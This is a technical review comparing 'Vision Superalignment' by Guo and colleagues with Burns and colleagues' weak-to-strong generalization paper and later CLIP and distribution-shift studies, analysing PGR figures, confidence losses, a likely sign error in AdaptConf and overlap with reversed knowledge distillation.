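# Jianyuan Guo's "Vision Superalignment" compared with Burns et al. and later weak-to-strong research

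## How the two papers train a strong model on weak labels

Superalignment is the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend when the systems are more capable than people. A standard way to steer a language model is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's outputs and training reinforces the behavior they rate highly. This works only as long as the raters can tell good output from bad. *Weak-to-strong generalization* (OpenAI, 2023) describes a case where they might not be able to, in which a model writes millions of lines of new and possibly dangerous code that even expert programmers would find very hard to understand. People would then be "weak supervisors" whose feedback would often be incomplete or wrong.

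Nobody can yet run that experiment with real people and a broadly superhuman system while also knowing the right answers. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) proposed a substitute in which a small model replaces the human supervisor and a much larger model replaces the superhuman system. The large model learns from the small model's labels, and the researchers check its answers against the correct ones. If it performs better than the small model, they call this weak-to-strong generalization.

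Two months later, a computer vision team applied the idea to image classifiers and named the subject "vision superalignment". The two papers use the same terms, and their training objectives are mostly the same as written. The training details determine whether the experiments are also the same, so those come first.

### Three steps and a ratio

Burns and colleagues, then at OpenAI, worked with language models from the GPT-4 family whose pretraining compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. Each experiment has three steps.

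1. They create the weak supervisor, or teacher, by finetuning a small pretrained model on ground-truth labels, meaning the dataset's own labels, which they treat as correct. For the language tasks they use one half of the dataset for this.
2. They have the supervisor label the other half and finetune a large pretrained model, the strong student, on those labels. The student never sees the correct answers.
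3. They finetune the same large model on ground-truth labels. Its score is the strong ceiling, an estimate of what the model can do on the task when nothing is wrong with the supervision.

The split in the first two steps matters because a model tends to be unusually accurate on examples it has trained on. The supervisor's labels for the unseen half show the mistakes it makes when it hasn't been given the answers. Burns and colleagues also kept related examples, such as questions about the same passage, together in one half, so that the supervisor could not learn answers to the unseen half from its training examples.

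To compare results across tasks they use the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student score − weak score) / (ceiling score − weak score)

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 70% and the ceiling is 80%, the PGR is 0.5. A PGR of 0 means the student did no better than its supervisor, and 1 means it reached the ceiling.

When a GPT-2-level model supervised GPT-4, plain finetuning typically recovered about half of the gap on language tasks, and adding a training term called the confidence loss raised that to nearly 80%. On reward modeling, where the model predicts which of two chatbot replies a person preferred, plain finetuning usually recovered only about 10%.

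The objective in step 2 rewards the student for reproducing the supervisor's labels, errors included, so with unlimited data the student should reproduce them perfectly, giving a PGR of zero. Burns and colleagues argue that the student can outperform its supervisor because pretraining has already given it a good internal representation of the task. The weak labels then mostly need to indicate which of the things the student can already do is wanted.

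Their measurements fit this explanation, although students also copied some of their supervisors' errors. Students often agreed with their supervisors at a higher rate than the supervisors were right. On the language tasks, stopping training when true accuracy peaked gave a PGR 15 percentage points higher than training to the end, though Burns and colleagues call this cheating because it requires the correct answers. Yet larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller students did, despite having more capacity to copy them.

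### The image experiment in the OpenAI paper

Burns and colleagues also report, in an appendix, trying the method on images. Their weak supervisor was AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012. It labeled photographs from the validation set of ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes, and got 56.6% of the labels right.

As students they used two networks pretrained with DINO, a method that learns from unlabeled images. One was a ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and the other a ViT-B/8, a vision transformer. They froze both networks and trained only a linear classifier on each network's features, a technique known as linear probing. They trained the classifiers on 40,000 of the validation images, about 40 per class, and tested them on the remaining 10,000.

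The ResNet-50 student reached 60.7%, against a ceiling of 63.7% with correct labels, which is a PGR of 57.8%. The ViT-B/8 student reached 64.2% against a ceiling of 74.9%, a PGR of 41.5%. The ViT improved on AlexNet by 7.6 points and the ResNet by only 4.1, but the ResNet has the higher PGR because its ceiling is much closer to AlexNet's score. PGR alone therefore can't be used to rank two students, and any comparison between papers also needs the raw accuracies.

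Burns and colleagues valued this experiment because it avoids a problem they call pretraining leakage. Their language models had read enormous amounts of human text, so they had probably seen human-level answers to the test tasks before training on any weak labels. The DINO networks had seen no class labels, so the students' gain over AlexNet came from knowledge of the images that no one had expressed as a classification. The experiment is small, with one supervisor, two students and one dataset, but it gave a positive result for weak-to-strong generalization in vision, with a ceiling and a PGR, before the vision paper appeared.

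### Knowledge distillation and the vision paper

Computer vision researchers had long trained one network on another's outputs. Knowledge distillation usually trains a small student network to match the output probabilities of a large, accurate teacher. These probabilities are called a soft label. Given a photograph of a husky, a teacher might assign 0.70 to "husky", 0.25 to "wolf" and almost nothing to "teapot", and the student learns from this that huskies look like wolves. A hard label keeps only the top class, so it omits this information. Practitioners often flatten the soft label with a setting called temperature, so that the smaller probabilities have more influence on training.

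*Weak-to-Strong Knowledge Distillation Accelerates Visual Learning*, by researchers at Princeton University, summarizes existing distillation methods as transfer from a stronger teacher to a weaker student, in order to compress a model or raise its final accuracy. When the weaker model teaches the stronger one, the procedure is called reversed distillation.

That is where Guo, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Vision Superalignment*, begin. They describe the inversion of roles themselves, and argue that a weak teacher's outputs still contain "dark knowledge" worth transferring. They name their own method "adaptive confidence distillation", and most of the methods they compare it with come from the distillation literature. One of these, FitNet, has the student match the teacher's intermediate features. Another, RKD, has it match the relations between samples. Burns and colleagues' confidence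 loss sits in the same tables, under the name AugConf, as one more distillation method. In their introduction, Guo and colleagues credit the OpenAI work with results in language processing and reinforcement learning. They do not mention the AlexNet experiment there. (The reinforcement learning is a slip: Burns and colleagues trained reward models and left out the reinforcement learning step.)

"Vision Superalignment" has six authors, of whom Jianyuan Guo and Hanting Chen contributed equally. Guo was at both Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab in Beijing and the University of Sydney, Chang Xu was at Sydney, and the other four were at Huawei. City University of Hong Kong's *Academic Staff* now lists Guo as an assistant professor of computer science whose research interests include model compression and efficient neural networks. The vision paper is labelled "Preprint", whereas Burns and colleagues published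 theirs in the proceedings of the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning.

### The confidence loss, in two versions

If plain finetuning leads a student to copy some of its supervisor's mistakes, an obvious remedy is to let the student's own opinion count for something. Burns and colleagues do this by adding a second term to the training objective:

loss = (1 − α) × CE(student, weak label) + α × CE(student, student's own hard label)

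CE stands for cross-entropy, the usual penalty in classification. For a hard label, it is minus the logarithm of the probability the student gives the labeled class, so it is near zero when that probability is close to 1 and large when it is close to 0. The first term pulls the student toward the supervisor's label, and the second pulls it toward its own current prediction. The weight α sets the balance between them, and α = 0 is plain finetuning.

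The two terms can also be read as a single target that mixes the two labels. Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 on a yes-or-no question, and the student's own hard label is "no". With α = 0.75, the target for "yes" is 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 0, or 0.175, so the combined target favors "no" even though the supervisor's label favors "yes".

In the OpenAI paper, α rises linearly from 0 over the first 20% of training to a fixed maximum of 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. Early in training, the student therefore learns almost entirely from the weak labels.

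Burns and colleagues also set the cutoff for turning the student's probability into a hard label so that exactly half of each batch counts as positive. This suits the language tasks, which all have two classes in roughly equal numbers. If a batch has 32 examples and the student gives 24 of them a probability above 0.5, only the 16 with the highest probabilities become a "yes". The even split makes it harder for the student to make the second term vanish by giving every example the same confident answer. The balancing had little or no effect for most pairs of models and datasets, but it helped significantly in a few.

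The loss works best when the gap between the models is widest. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, it raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. For smaller students, it did slightly worse than plain finetuning. Much of the gain came, as intended, from students copying fewer of their supervisors' errors, since students trained with the loss agreed less with their supervisors, mainly on examples where the supervisor was wrong.

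Guo and colleagues print the same weighted sum and attribute it to Burns et al., but in their version, AugConf, the student's hard label is its top class. The formula has no cutoff and no balancing. They treat α as a hand-tuned setting and vary it from 0.1 to 0.9 in one set of tests. Dropping the balancing is defensible because Burns and colleagues consider it practical only when there are few classes, and the main vision datasets have 100 or 1,000. Still, a method that outperforms AugConf has only been shown to beat a simplified version of the original loss.

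| | Confidence loss (Burns and colleagues) | AugConf (Guo and colleagues) | AdaptConf (Guo and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on the student's own label | α, the same for every example | α, the same for every image | β, computed for each image |
| Change during training | Rises from 0 to 0.5 or 0.75 over the first 20% | None in the printed formula | Follows the student's probabilities |
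| Student's hard label | Above or below a cutoff that splits the batch in half | Top class | Top class |

They object to AugConf because α needs tuning and its best value changes from one setting to another. Later work on language models partly supports this. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) compares the original confidence loss with several alternatives and criticizes it because its warm-up phase needs careful tuning. On a harmlessness dataset with small GPT-2 models, the confidence loss beat plain cross-entropy in one pairing out of three (94.51% against 93.88%) and fell slightly short in the other two. The gaps between the weak and strong models were narrow in these pairings, and Burns and colleagues had also found little benefit from the loss in such cases.

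### What AdaptConf's weight does

Guo and colleagues' answer is AdaptConf, which replaces the constant α with a weight β that depends on the image. The idea is that a student whose soft label lies close to its hard label is confident, and that confidence can help to decide which of two conflicting labels to believe. The weight, they write, lets the strong model "discern when to prioritize its own predictions" over the teacher's guidance, and the reverse. The printed formula is:

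β = exp(CE(student, student's hard label)) / [exp(CE(student, student's hard label)) + exp(CE(student, teacher's hard label))]

It simplifies a good deal. Let p_max be the probability that the student gives to its own top class, and p_w the probability that the student gives to the teacher's top class. The first cross-entropy is −log p_max and the second is −log p_w. Taking the exponential of each gives 1/p_max and 1/p_w, so

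β = (1/p_max) / (1/p_max + 1/p_w) = p_w / (p_w + p_max)

If the student and teacher choose the same class, p_w and p_max are equal and β is 0.5, however confident the student is. If they disagree, and the student gives a probability of 0.90 to its own answer and 0.05 to the teacher's, β is 0.05/0.95, or about 0.05. The student's own label then gets about 5% of the weight and the teacher's gets about 95%.

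This is the opposite of what the accompanying text describes. The student confidently contradicts a weaker model, yet the formula gives the student's prediction almost no weight. The weight on the student's prediction, β, can never exceed 0.5, because p_w can never exceed p_max, the probability of the student's top class. Burns and colleagues, by contrast, gave their largest students' own labels a weight of 0.75 after warm-up.

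The formula is probably missing a minus sign in front of each cross-entropy. Cross-entropy is high when the student assigns a label low probability, so exponentials of cross-entropy give more weight to the label with lower probability. With the minus signs, β = p_max / (p_w + p_max), which matches the behavior described in the text.

| Case | p_max | p_w | β as printed | β with minus signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
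| Same top class | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Disagreement, student unsure | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Disagreement, student confident | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

With either sign, the teacher's top class is the only part of its output that affects β. A teacher that barely prefers "wolf" to "husky" therefore affects the weight as much as one that is certain.

Raising the temperature weakens the effect but does not reverse it. Guo and colleagues apply a temperature T when they compute the cross-entropies, and test values from 0.1 to 8. In the confident disagreement above, the student's two probabilities are in a ratio of 18 to 1. Applying a temperature of 4 to the student's probabilities reduces that ratio to about 2 to 1 and raises the printed β from 0.05 to 0.33. A temperature of 8 raises it to 0.41, still below 0.5.

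I derived all of this from the printed formula, but the reported accuracies come from code, which Guo and colleagues released in a repository called vision_weak_to_strong. The printed formula could easily be missing a minus sign that the code has. Their analysis of β doesn't show whether it is. They found that the share of images with β = 0.5 grew during training, as one would expect if the student came to agree with the teacher more often, but agreement gives β = 0.5 with either sign. Counting the images with β above 0.5 on which the student and teacher disagree would settle the question, since the printed formula allows none.

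Other signs suggest that the printed loss doesn't fully describe the training. Many of the experiments also use ground-truth labels, but neither printed loss has a term for them. The appendix lists thresholds of 8 and 0.25 for two stages of few-shot learning (classification from a handful of examples) and 0.5 for the runs with noisy labels, but the formulas contain no threshold, and 8 is too large to be a cutoff on a probability.

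The sign affects how to interpret the results. At α = 0.5, AugConf and AdaptConf treat an image identically when the student and teacher agree, and differ only when the student and teacher disagree. If the code follows the printed formula, any advantage of AdaptConf over that version of AugConf came from giving more weight to the weak teacher's labels on the images where they disagree. If the code uses the minus signs, the advantage came from giving those labels less weight, which is the explanation Guo and colleagues give.

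## Alignment analogy or distillation in reverse

In some of the experiments in "Vision Superalignment", the student learns only from the weaker teacher's predictions, as in the OpenAI work. These runs can serve as an analogy for people supervising a system more capable than they are. In most of the experiments, the student also learns from the dataset's ground-truth labels. These runs are reversed distillation, because anyone who already has the right answers doesn't need a weak supervisor to provide them.

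### Students that learned only from the teacher

Guo and colleagues report teacher-only results for seven pairs of networks. Five pairs use CIFAR-100, a set of 60,000 tiny photographs in 100 classes. The teachers there are compact networks such as MobileNetV2, and the students are larger convolutional networks. In the other two pairs the student is a ViT-B, a vision transformer pretrained with MAE, a method in which a network learns to fill in hidden parts of images and needs no class labels. A ResNet-50 teaches it on ImageNet, and a ResNet-101 teaches it on iNaturalist, a collection of photographs of 8,142 species. (The text describes the 2018 edition of iNaturalist, while the table's caption names the 2019 edition.)

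The paper reports accuracies but no PGR. The table below gives PGRs calculated from those accuracies with Burns and colleagues' formula, with the same student trained on ground-truth labels as the ceiling. The last column gives the PGR for ordinary knowledge distillation, which has no confidence term.

| Dataset | Teacher → student | Teacher (%) | AdaptConf student (%) | Ceiling (%) | PGR, AdaptConf | PGR, plain distillation |
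|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | ShuffleNetV1 → WRN-40-2 | 72.40 | 76.66 | 77.20 | 89% | 84% |
| CIFAR-100 | ShuffleNetV2 → ResNet32×4 | 74.44 | 79.04 | 79.90 | 84% | 70% |
| CIFAR-100 | ShuffleNetV1 → ResNet32×4 | 72.40 | 78.48 | 79.90 | 81% | 74% |
| CIFAR-100 | MobileNetV2 → VGG13 | 66.85 | 72.93 | 75.26 | 72% | 63% |
| CIFAR-100 | MobileNetV2 → ResNet-50 | 66.85 | 74.67 | 80.43 | 58% | 48% |
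| ImageNet | ResNet-50 → ViT-B | 80.36 | 82.51 | 83.53 | 68% | 62% |
| iNaturalist | ResNet-101 → ViT-B | 67.42 | 71.99 | 75.28 | 58% | 53% |

Guo and colleagues tried four or five training methods on each teacher-student pair, and all 34 of the resulting students beat their teachers. This is the paper's best evidence for the analogy, and it doesn't depend on AdaptConf. Plain distillation produced between 83% and 95% of AdaptConf's improvement over the teacher, and its accuracy was only 0.2 to 1.4 points lower. AdaptConf's lead over AugConf, the simplified version of the OpenAI loss, was only 0.1 to 0.4 points. Some of that lead could be chance, because the paper doesn't report the spread between repeated runs, although AdaptConf was ahead in all seven pairs.

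In the CIFAR-100 results, the gap between teacher and ceiling ranges from 4.8 to 13.6 points, and the PGR falls with each increase in the gap. Burns and colleagues found that the PGR for a given supervisor fell as the student grew on chess puzzles, but rose on language tasks. Five pairs are too few to establish a trend, especially since the architectures change along with the gap. But superalignment concerns wide gaps, so a PGR that shrinks as the gap widens would count against the analogy.

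Guo and colleagues also argue for studying vision because convolutional networks passed human accuracy on ImageNet as early as 2015. In their view, superhuman models already exist in this field and researchers need ways to control them. This is a reason to care about the subject, but it doesn't affect the experiments. The results would be the same if people still classified ImageNet photographs better than any network, because every supervisor in the experiments is another network.

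### Most runs include the ground-truth labels

"Vision Superalignment" claims in its abstract that its method surpasses "fine-tuning strong models with whole datasets". In a weak-to-strong experiment, that would mean a performance gap recovered (PGR) above 1. No student trained only on its teacher's outputs reaches that level, and all seven AdaptConf students finish 0.5 to 5.8 points below their ceilings.

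The claim rests on runs in which the student trains on both the ground-truth labels and the teacher's predictions. With AdaptConf, the student beats the same model trained on ground-truth labels alone by 0.55 to 2.06 points in eleven CIFAR-100 pairs, by about 0.7 points in two pairs of convolutional networks on ImageNet, and by 0.33 and 0.75 points for the ViT-B on ImageNet and iNaturalist. These gains are useful for building a better classifier, but they provide little evidence about weak supervision, because the student has all the ground-truth labels that define the ceiling as well as the teacher's predictions.

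In the ViT-B results, the student reaches 83.86% on ImageNet with both the teacher and the ground-truth labels. Removing the teacher lowers accuracy by 0.33 points, and removing the labels lowers it by 1.35. On iNaturalist the corresponding drops are 0.75 and 4.04 points.

In the few-shot tests, a ResNet36 student has to recognize new classes from one or five examples each. For the first training stage, the paper reports gains of 2.59 to 3.38 points over the student without a teacher, but the gains calculated from the accuracies in the same table are only 0.51 to 1.38 points. In the second stage, two of the four teachers (65.26% and 66.51%) aren't weak, because they score higher than the student does without a teacher (65.08%). With the better of these two teachers, the AdaptConf student reaches 65.95%, which is below its teacher's accuracy.

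In another set of tests, the researchers corrupt a share of the dataset's labels, either at random or by swapping similar classes, such as "truck" for "automobile". On CIFAR-10, a ten-class relative of CIFAR-100, the AdaptConf student has the same accuracy as the student without a teacher. On CIFAR-100, its accuracy is 0.44 and 0.81 points higher. The supervision is flawed, as human supervision of a superhuman system would be, but the flaws are artificial. Burns and colleagues replaced a weak model's errors with random ones at the same rate and found that students trained on these labels did much better, because random errors contain no pattern to learn.

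The abstract also claims to beat "strong-to-strong generalization", but none of the tables includes a student taught by a network of its own size.

### Earlier students that outperformed their teachers

Burns and colleagues distinguish their work from earlier research in which the student was at least as capable as the teacher. They say the students in two such papers started from random weights and had access to ground-truth labels. Their own students differ on both points, and Burns and colleagues also want a much wider capability gap between student and teacher, comparable to a third grader supervising a twelfth grader.

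By these standards, most of the vision paper belongs with the earlier research. Its CIFAR-100 students and its convolutional ImageNet students follow conventional distillation recipes, with 240 and 100 training epochs respectively, and the paper doesn't mention pretraining for either group. This is odd for a paper about vision foundation models, which Guo and colleagues define as networks pretrained on ImageNet. The ViT-B is the only student in the classification and transfer tests that fits this definition.

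Initialization matters because Burns and colleagues credit their students' success to abilities acquired in pretraining. An untrained network has no such abilities, so if it outperforms its teacher, the cause must be something else, such as a better architecture, the training procedure or the form of the labels.

One of the two earlier papers is *Born-Again Neural Networks* (2018), in which Furlanello, Lipton and colleagues trained randomly initialized students on the outputs of teachers with the same architecture. On CIFAR-100, four DenseNet students beat their teachers by 0.8 to 1.3 points. These students were trained without ground-truth labels, so the OpenAI paper's description isn't quite right. Adding the labels made all four slightly worse.

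Furlanello and colleagues also tried weaker teachers. Their DenseNet scored 82.31% when it learned from ground-truth labels. When a Wide-ResNet that scored 69.95% taught the same DenseNet architecture, the student reached 75.07%, a PGR of 41%. A better Wide-ResNet, at 74.68%, produced a student at 81.51%, a PGR of 90%. Two still better teachers, both below 82.31%, produced students that scored above it. Furlanello and colleagues don't state separately which labels these students saw, but they use the same name for runs on teacher outputs alone. If these students also learned only from teacher outputs, weak-to-strong generalization on CIFAR-100 was in print almost six years before "Vision Superalignment", with similar PGRs. Guo and colleagues cite the earlier paper, but only for its experiments with networks of equal size.

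The other precedent is Noisy Student. Xie, Luong and colleagues (2019), in *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification*, trained a teacher on ImageNet, used it to label a large collection of other photographs, and trained a student on both sets. In the first round, the teacher had 66 million parameters and 85.0% accuracy, and the student had 480 million parameters and reached 87.6%. The student architecture reached only 85.5% when trained on ImageNet's labels alone. Guo and colleagues describe this, too, as distillation between models of equal size, although the student had seven times as many parameters as its teacher. The student had ground-truth labels, as Burns and colleagues say, but it also had about 81 million additional photographs.

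Xie and colleagues used noise to explain how a student can outperform a teacher whose soft labels it is supposed to copy. The teacher labels clean images, while the student has to give the same answers for distorted versions, with parts of its network randomly switched off. When the teacher and student were the same size and there were 1.3 million unlabeled images, the student reached 83.9% accuracy with noise and 83.2% without it, compared with 83.3% for the teacher. With 130 million images, the student outperformed the teacher by 1.1 points with noise and 0.3 points without it.

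Guo and colleagues train the ViT-B with strong image distortions and randomly dropped layers. These could explain some of its improvement over its teachers, but Guo and colleagues don't test for this.

### Why even a poor teacher can help

*Vision Superalignment* does not cite its closest precedent, *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation via Label Smoothing Regularization* (Yuan, Tay and colleagues, 2019). In that paper's "Reversed Knowledge Distillation" experiments on CIFAR-100, small networks taught larger ones that also saw the ground-truth labels, and the larger networks gained 0.5 to 1.5 points. Guo and colleagues also had compact networks teach larger ones on CIFAR-100 with ground-truth labels, and AdaptConf gained 0.55 to 1.35 points.

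Yuan and colleagues then tried a much worse teacher, a ResNet18 trained for one epoch that got 15.48% of test images right. A MobileNetV2 that learned from this teacher and the ground-truth labels still improved from 68.38% to 70.65%. Such a teacher's outputs can't contain much information about which classes resemble one another, so the researchers looked for another explanation.

They found it in label smoothing, a standard trick that moves a little probability from the labeled class to all the others. The two training targets have almost the same form:

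label smoothing: target = (1 − α) × ground-truth label + α × equal probability for every class

distillation: target = (1 − α) × ground-truth label + α × teacher's probabilities

(The second line holds exactly at a temperature of 1.) Suppose there are 100 classes, α is 0.1 and the photograph shows a husky. Label smoothing sets the target for "husky" at 0.901 and for every other class at 0.001. If a teacher gives "husky" a probability of 0.4 and "wolf" 0.3, distillation sets their targets at 0.94 and 0.03. Both methods discourage overconfidence in the network, which tends to improve its accuracy on new images. The ground-truth label still dominates, so a teacher that is usually wrong does little damage. A higher temperature makes the two methods more similar.

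Yuan and colleagues tested replacing the teacher with a fixed formula that favors the labeled class and treats all the others alike. A ResNet18 on CIFAR-100 gained 1.49 points from the formula and 1.32 from a real ResNet-50 teacher. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 gained 0.65 points from the formula, while Guo and colleagues' ResNet-50 gained 0.72 from AdaptConf and a MobileNetV1 teacher.

Despite that similarity, the MobileNetV1 teacher seems to have added something beyond label smoothing, since Guo and colleagues' ImageNet recipe already includes smoothing. Furlanello and colleagues also found evidence that class similarities matter. When they shuffled the teacher's probabilities among the classes it had not chosen, students still beat their teachers, but by 0.3 to 0.5 points instead of 0.8 to 1.3. Smoothing can account for part of the gain from a weak teacher, and possibly most of it in some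 runs. A control with no teacher, like the one Yuan and colleagues ran, would show how much, but the vision paper doesn't have one.

Yuan and colleagues' results also cast doubt on one of the vision paper's arguments for confidence losses. When Guo and colleagues used a MobileNetV2 to teach a ResNet-50 with ground-truth labels available, plain distillation lowered the student's accuracy from 80.43% to 78.64%, and only AugConf and AdaptConf raised it. They suggest that a student needs its own predictions in the loss when the teacher is this weak. Yuan and colleagues used the same two architectures on the same dataset, and plain distillation raised the student's accuracy by 1.14 points. They had searched for the best temperature and mixing weight, so the drop in the vision paper may come from its settings.

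Reversed distillation can be useful for reasons unrelated to alignment. *Weak-to-Strong Knowledge Distillation Accelerates Visual Learning* presents it as a way to shorten training. The student learns from a weaker teacher only until the student surpasses it, and in the best case reaches a target accuracy in about a fifth of the usual epochs.

### Whether the teacher had already seen the images

Label smoothing, as Yuan and colleagues use it, needs ground-truth labels. A teacher that is right 15% of the time can't train a good classifier by itself. Label smoothing therefore doesn't seem to explain the teacher-only runs, though this depends on which images the teacher labeled.

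Guo and colleagues describe no split like the one OpenAI used to keep supervisors from labeling their own training examples. They list the standard training and validation sets and follow standard distillation recipes, in which teacher and student normally share the training images. Their teachers therefore probably labeled images whose ground-truth labels they had already learned. The scores also support this inference, since a student trained on only half of CIFAR-100 would be unlikely to finish within 0.54 points of a ceiling model trained on all of it.

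If the inference is right, the supervision was better than the teachers' test scores suggest. Furlanello and colleagues note that teachers generally reach 100% accuracy on the CIFAR training images, and suggest this may be why their image classifiers could learn from teacher outputs alone, while their language models also needed the real labels. Compact teachers such as MobileNetV2 may not reach 100%, but suppose one scores 72% on new images and 95% on its training images. A student that reaches 78% after training on those same images has learned from labels that are 5% wrong, but its PGR is calculated as if 28% were wrong. The teacher's soft labels would also be close to a smoothed version of the ground truth, so the label smoothing explanation would apply to the teacher-only runs as well.

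### Which runs keep the conditions of the original

The OpenAI experiments are an analogy for superalignment because the student already has knowledge of its own, it isn't given the correct answers, and the supervisor labels problems whose answers it hasn't seen. The table compares the vision paper's classification and transfer runs with these conditions.

| Runs | Pretrained student | No ground-truth labels | Teacher labels unseen images |
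|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional students with ground-truth labels (13 pairs) | No | No | Not described |
| Convolutional students, teacher only (5 pairs) | No | Yes | Not described |
| ViT-B with ground-truth labels (2 pairs) | Yes | No | Not described |
| ViT-B, teacher only (2 pairs) | Yes | Yes | Not described |

Only the two teacher-only ViT-B runs come close. Like the AlexNet and DINO experiment, they avoid pretraining leakage. The iNaturalist run is more informative because its gap between teacher and ceiling is 7.9 points, against 3.2 on ImageNet, and because its student had pretrained on ImageNet photographs, so the iNaturalist training images were new to it.

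The choice between the two readings of the paper depends on whether the ResNet-101 teacher labeled photographs it had trained on. If it labeled new photographs, the PGR of 58% on iNaturalist is a real weak-to-strong result. If it labeled its own training photographs, the student had help that people could not give a superhuman system on problems they have never solved. Guo and colleagues could have removed the doubt by dividing the training set before training the teacher, as some later studies do.

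## How later vision and multimodal studies tested and extended the method

Some later papers mention "Vision Superalignment" only briefly, as the vision example of weak-to-strong research. Li, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Weak-to-Strong Generalization for CLIP-based Classification*, cite it alongside Burns and colleagues for showing that weak-to-strong generalization works "in LLMs". This is wrong about Guo and colleagues, who trained image classifiers and no language models. Some papers also use AdaptConf as a baseline. Li and colleagues test it, as do Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, who list its results under the name "V-sup".

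Studies that combine images and text don't always cite Guo and colleagues' vision paper. *Transferable Model-agnostic Vision-Language Model Adaptation for Efficient Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, by Park, Song and colleagues, cites Burns and colleagues and Yuan and colleagues as examples of reverse knowledge distillation, but does not cite Guo and colleagues. *TraceICL* (2026), on choosing worked examples for a multimodal model's prompt, also cites Burns and colleagues.

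The two head-to-head tests, by Li and by Jeon, are the most useful evidence here. In both, the supervisor labels images it did not train on and the student sees no ground-truth labels, so the main doubt about Guo and colleagues' AdaptConf scores does not apply to the scores from these tests.

### CLIP as the student

Li and colleagues use CLIP, an image-text model trained on pictures and their captions from the web, as the strong student. CLIP has one encoder for images and one for text, and each turns its input into a list of numbers called an embedding. Pretraining gave matching pictures and captions similar embeddings, so CLIP can classify a picture without further training (zero-shot classification) by checking whether the picture's embedding is closer to that of "a photo of a teapot" or "a photo of a kettle".

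The supervisors are ordinary image classifiers (ResNets and vision transformers). The data come from DomainNet, which has 345 kinds of object in six styles: clip art, infographics, paintings, quick drawings, photographs and sketches. For each style, the researchers train a supervisor on the training set, have it label 80% of the test set, and train CLIP on those labels. The remaining 20% appears to be for the final scores, though the paper's notation for the split is inconsistent.

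They use each training loss to adapt CLIP in two ways, by linear probing on its image embeddings and by prompt tuning, which learns a few artificial words to put before each class name. The table gives average accuracy over the six styles, with PGRs calculated from those averages. The supervisors average 58.47% and the ceiling is 66.54%.

| Training loss | Linear probe (%) | PGR | Prompt tuning (%) | PGR |
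|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 57.66 | −10% | 55.41 | −38% |
| Plain distillation | 61.07 | 32% | 60.82 | 29% |
| Confidence loss (Burns and colleagues) | 54.01 | −55% | 57.47 | −12% |
| AdaptConf | 60.69 | 28% | 60.85 | 29% |

AdaptConf and plain distillation are about even. The runs used five random seeds, but the paper doesn't report how much the results varied between them, so a gap of 0.4 points could be due to chance.

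The confidence loss does badly because of two styles, infographics and quick drawings, on which the supervisors are also least accurate. With linear probes, it scores 18.37% on infographics, compared with the supervisor's 31.71%, and 30.59% on quick drawings, compared with 46.70%. On the other four styles it stays within 3.3 points of plain distillation. A likely cause is that the loss strengthened the student's own answers while those answers were still poor, which Burns and colleagues' warm-up was meant to prevent.

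AdaptConf beats plain distillation on OfficeHome, a smaller collection of everyday objects in four styles. With prompt tuning, the reported averages are 73.20% for AdaptConf and 71.02% for plain distillation. The four scores behind them average 73.70% and 71.45%, but the lead is about 2.2 points either way. AdaptConf also leads by 3.2 to 4.2 points on DomainNet clip art with two other versions of CLIP. But when the student is BLIP, another image-text model, plain distillation is again ahead on DomainNet, by 0.1 points with linear probes and 0.4 with prompt tuning. The order in these tests depends on the dataset and the student, whereas AdaptConf was always ahead in Guo and colleagues' own teacher-only runs.

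### Class prototypes

The best method in Li and colleagues' tests is their own, class prototype learning. It works like this.

1. For each class, take CLIP's text embedding of "a photo of a [class name]". This is the class's starting prototype.
2. For each training image, measure the cosine similarity between the image's embedding and every prototype, and convert the similarities into probabilities.
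3. Adjust the prototypes so that these probabilities move closer to the supervisor's soft label. CLIP's encoders do not change.
4. At test time, choose the class whose prototype is most similar to the image.

Written out, with r for the image embedding, c_i for the prototype of class i and τ for the temperature:

student probability of class i = exp(cos(c_i, r) / τ) / Σ_j exp(cos(c_j, r) / τ)

The method averages 64.74% on DomainNet, a PGR of 78%, and does best on every style except quick drawings. It uses the plain distillation loss, with no confidence term, so its 3.67-point lead over the best alternative comes from the form of the classifier and its starting point. This lead is larger than any improvement from AdaptConf's confidence term on the six-style test. Li and colleagues report no run that combines the method with that term.

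The supervisor's accuracy hardly affects this student's accuracy. On clip art, a supervisor that scored 51.33% produced a student at 71.91%, and one that scored 69.47% produced a student at 72.47%. (The table calls this student BLIP, but its ceiling is the one from the CLIP runs.) An extra eighteen points of supervisor accuracy raised the student's accuracy by about half a point. The PGR is 90% with the worse supervisor and 63% with the better one, so it rises with the gap here, whereas it fell in Guo and colleagues' CIFAR-100 runs. The rise is mostly arithmetic, because if the student reaches the same accuracy with either supervisor, the worse supervisor makes the recovered share look larger.

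These results fit Burns and colleagues' idea that weak labels bring out what the student already knows, but they also raise the problem of pretraining leakage again, because CLIP was trained on captions that people wrote and the prototypes start from the class names. Measuring what the supervisor added would require CLIP's zero-shot score on each style, which the DomainNet results don't include. If zero-shot CLIP already scored 70% on clip art, for example, the weak labels would have contributed only about two points. Quick drawings, the only one of the six styles where the prototypes lose to plain distillation, also suggest that the gains depend on what CLIP already knows, since Li and colleagues note that its zero-shot ability is low on them.

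### AdaptConf on AlexNet and DINO

Jeon and colleagues reran the OpenAI paper's image experiment, in which AlexNet supervises a DINO ViT-B/8, and added AdaptConf. They ran the original implementations of both confidence losses, so their AdaptConf scores don't depend on whether the printed formula is missing a minus sign.

On ImageNet, the supervisor scored 54.90% and the ceiling was 74.49%. Over ten runs, plain finetuning averaged 66.83%, AdaptConf 67.88% and the loss from Burns et al. 68.26%, corresponding to PGRs of 61%, 66% and 68%. The standard deviations were 0.12 points or less, so the ranking is probably real. AdaptConf beat plain finetuning by about a point but scored slightly below the Burns et al. loss, which it was designed to improve on.

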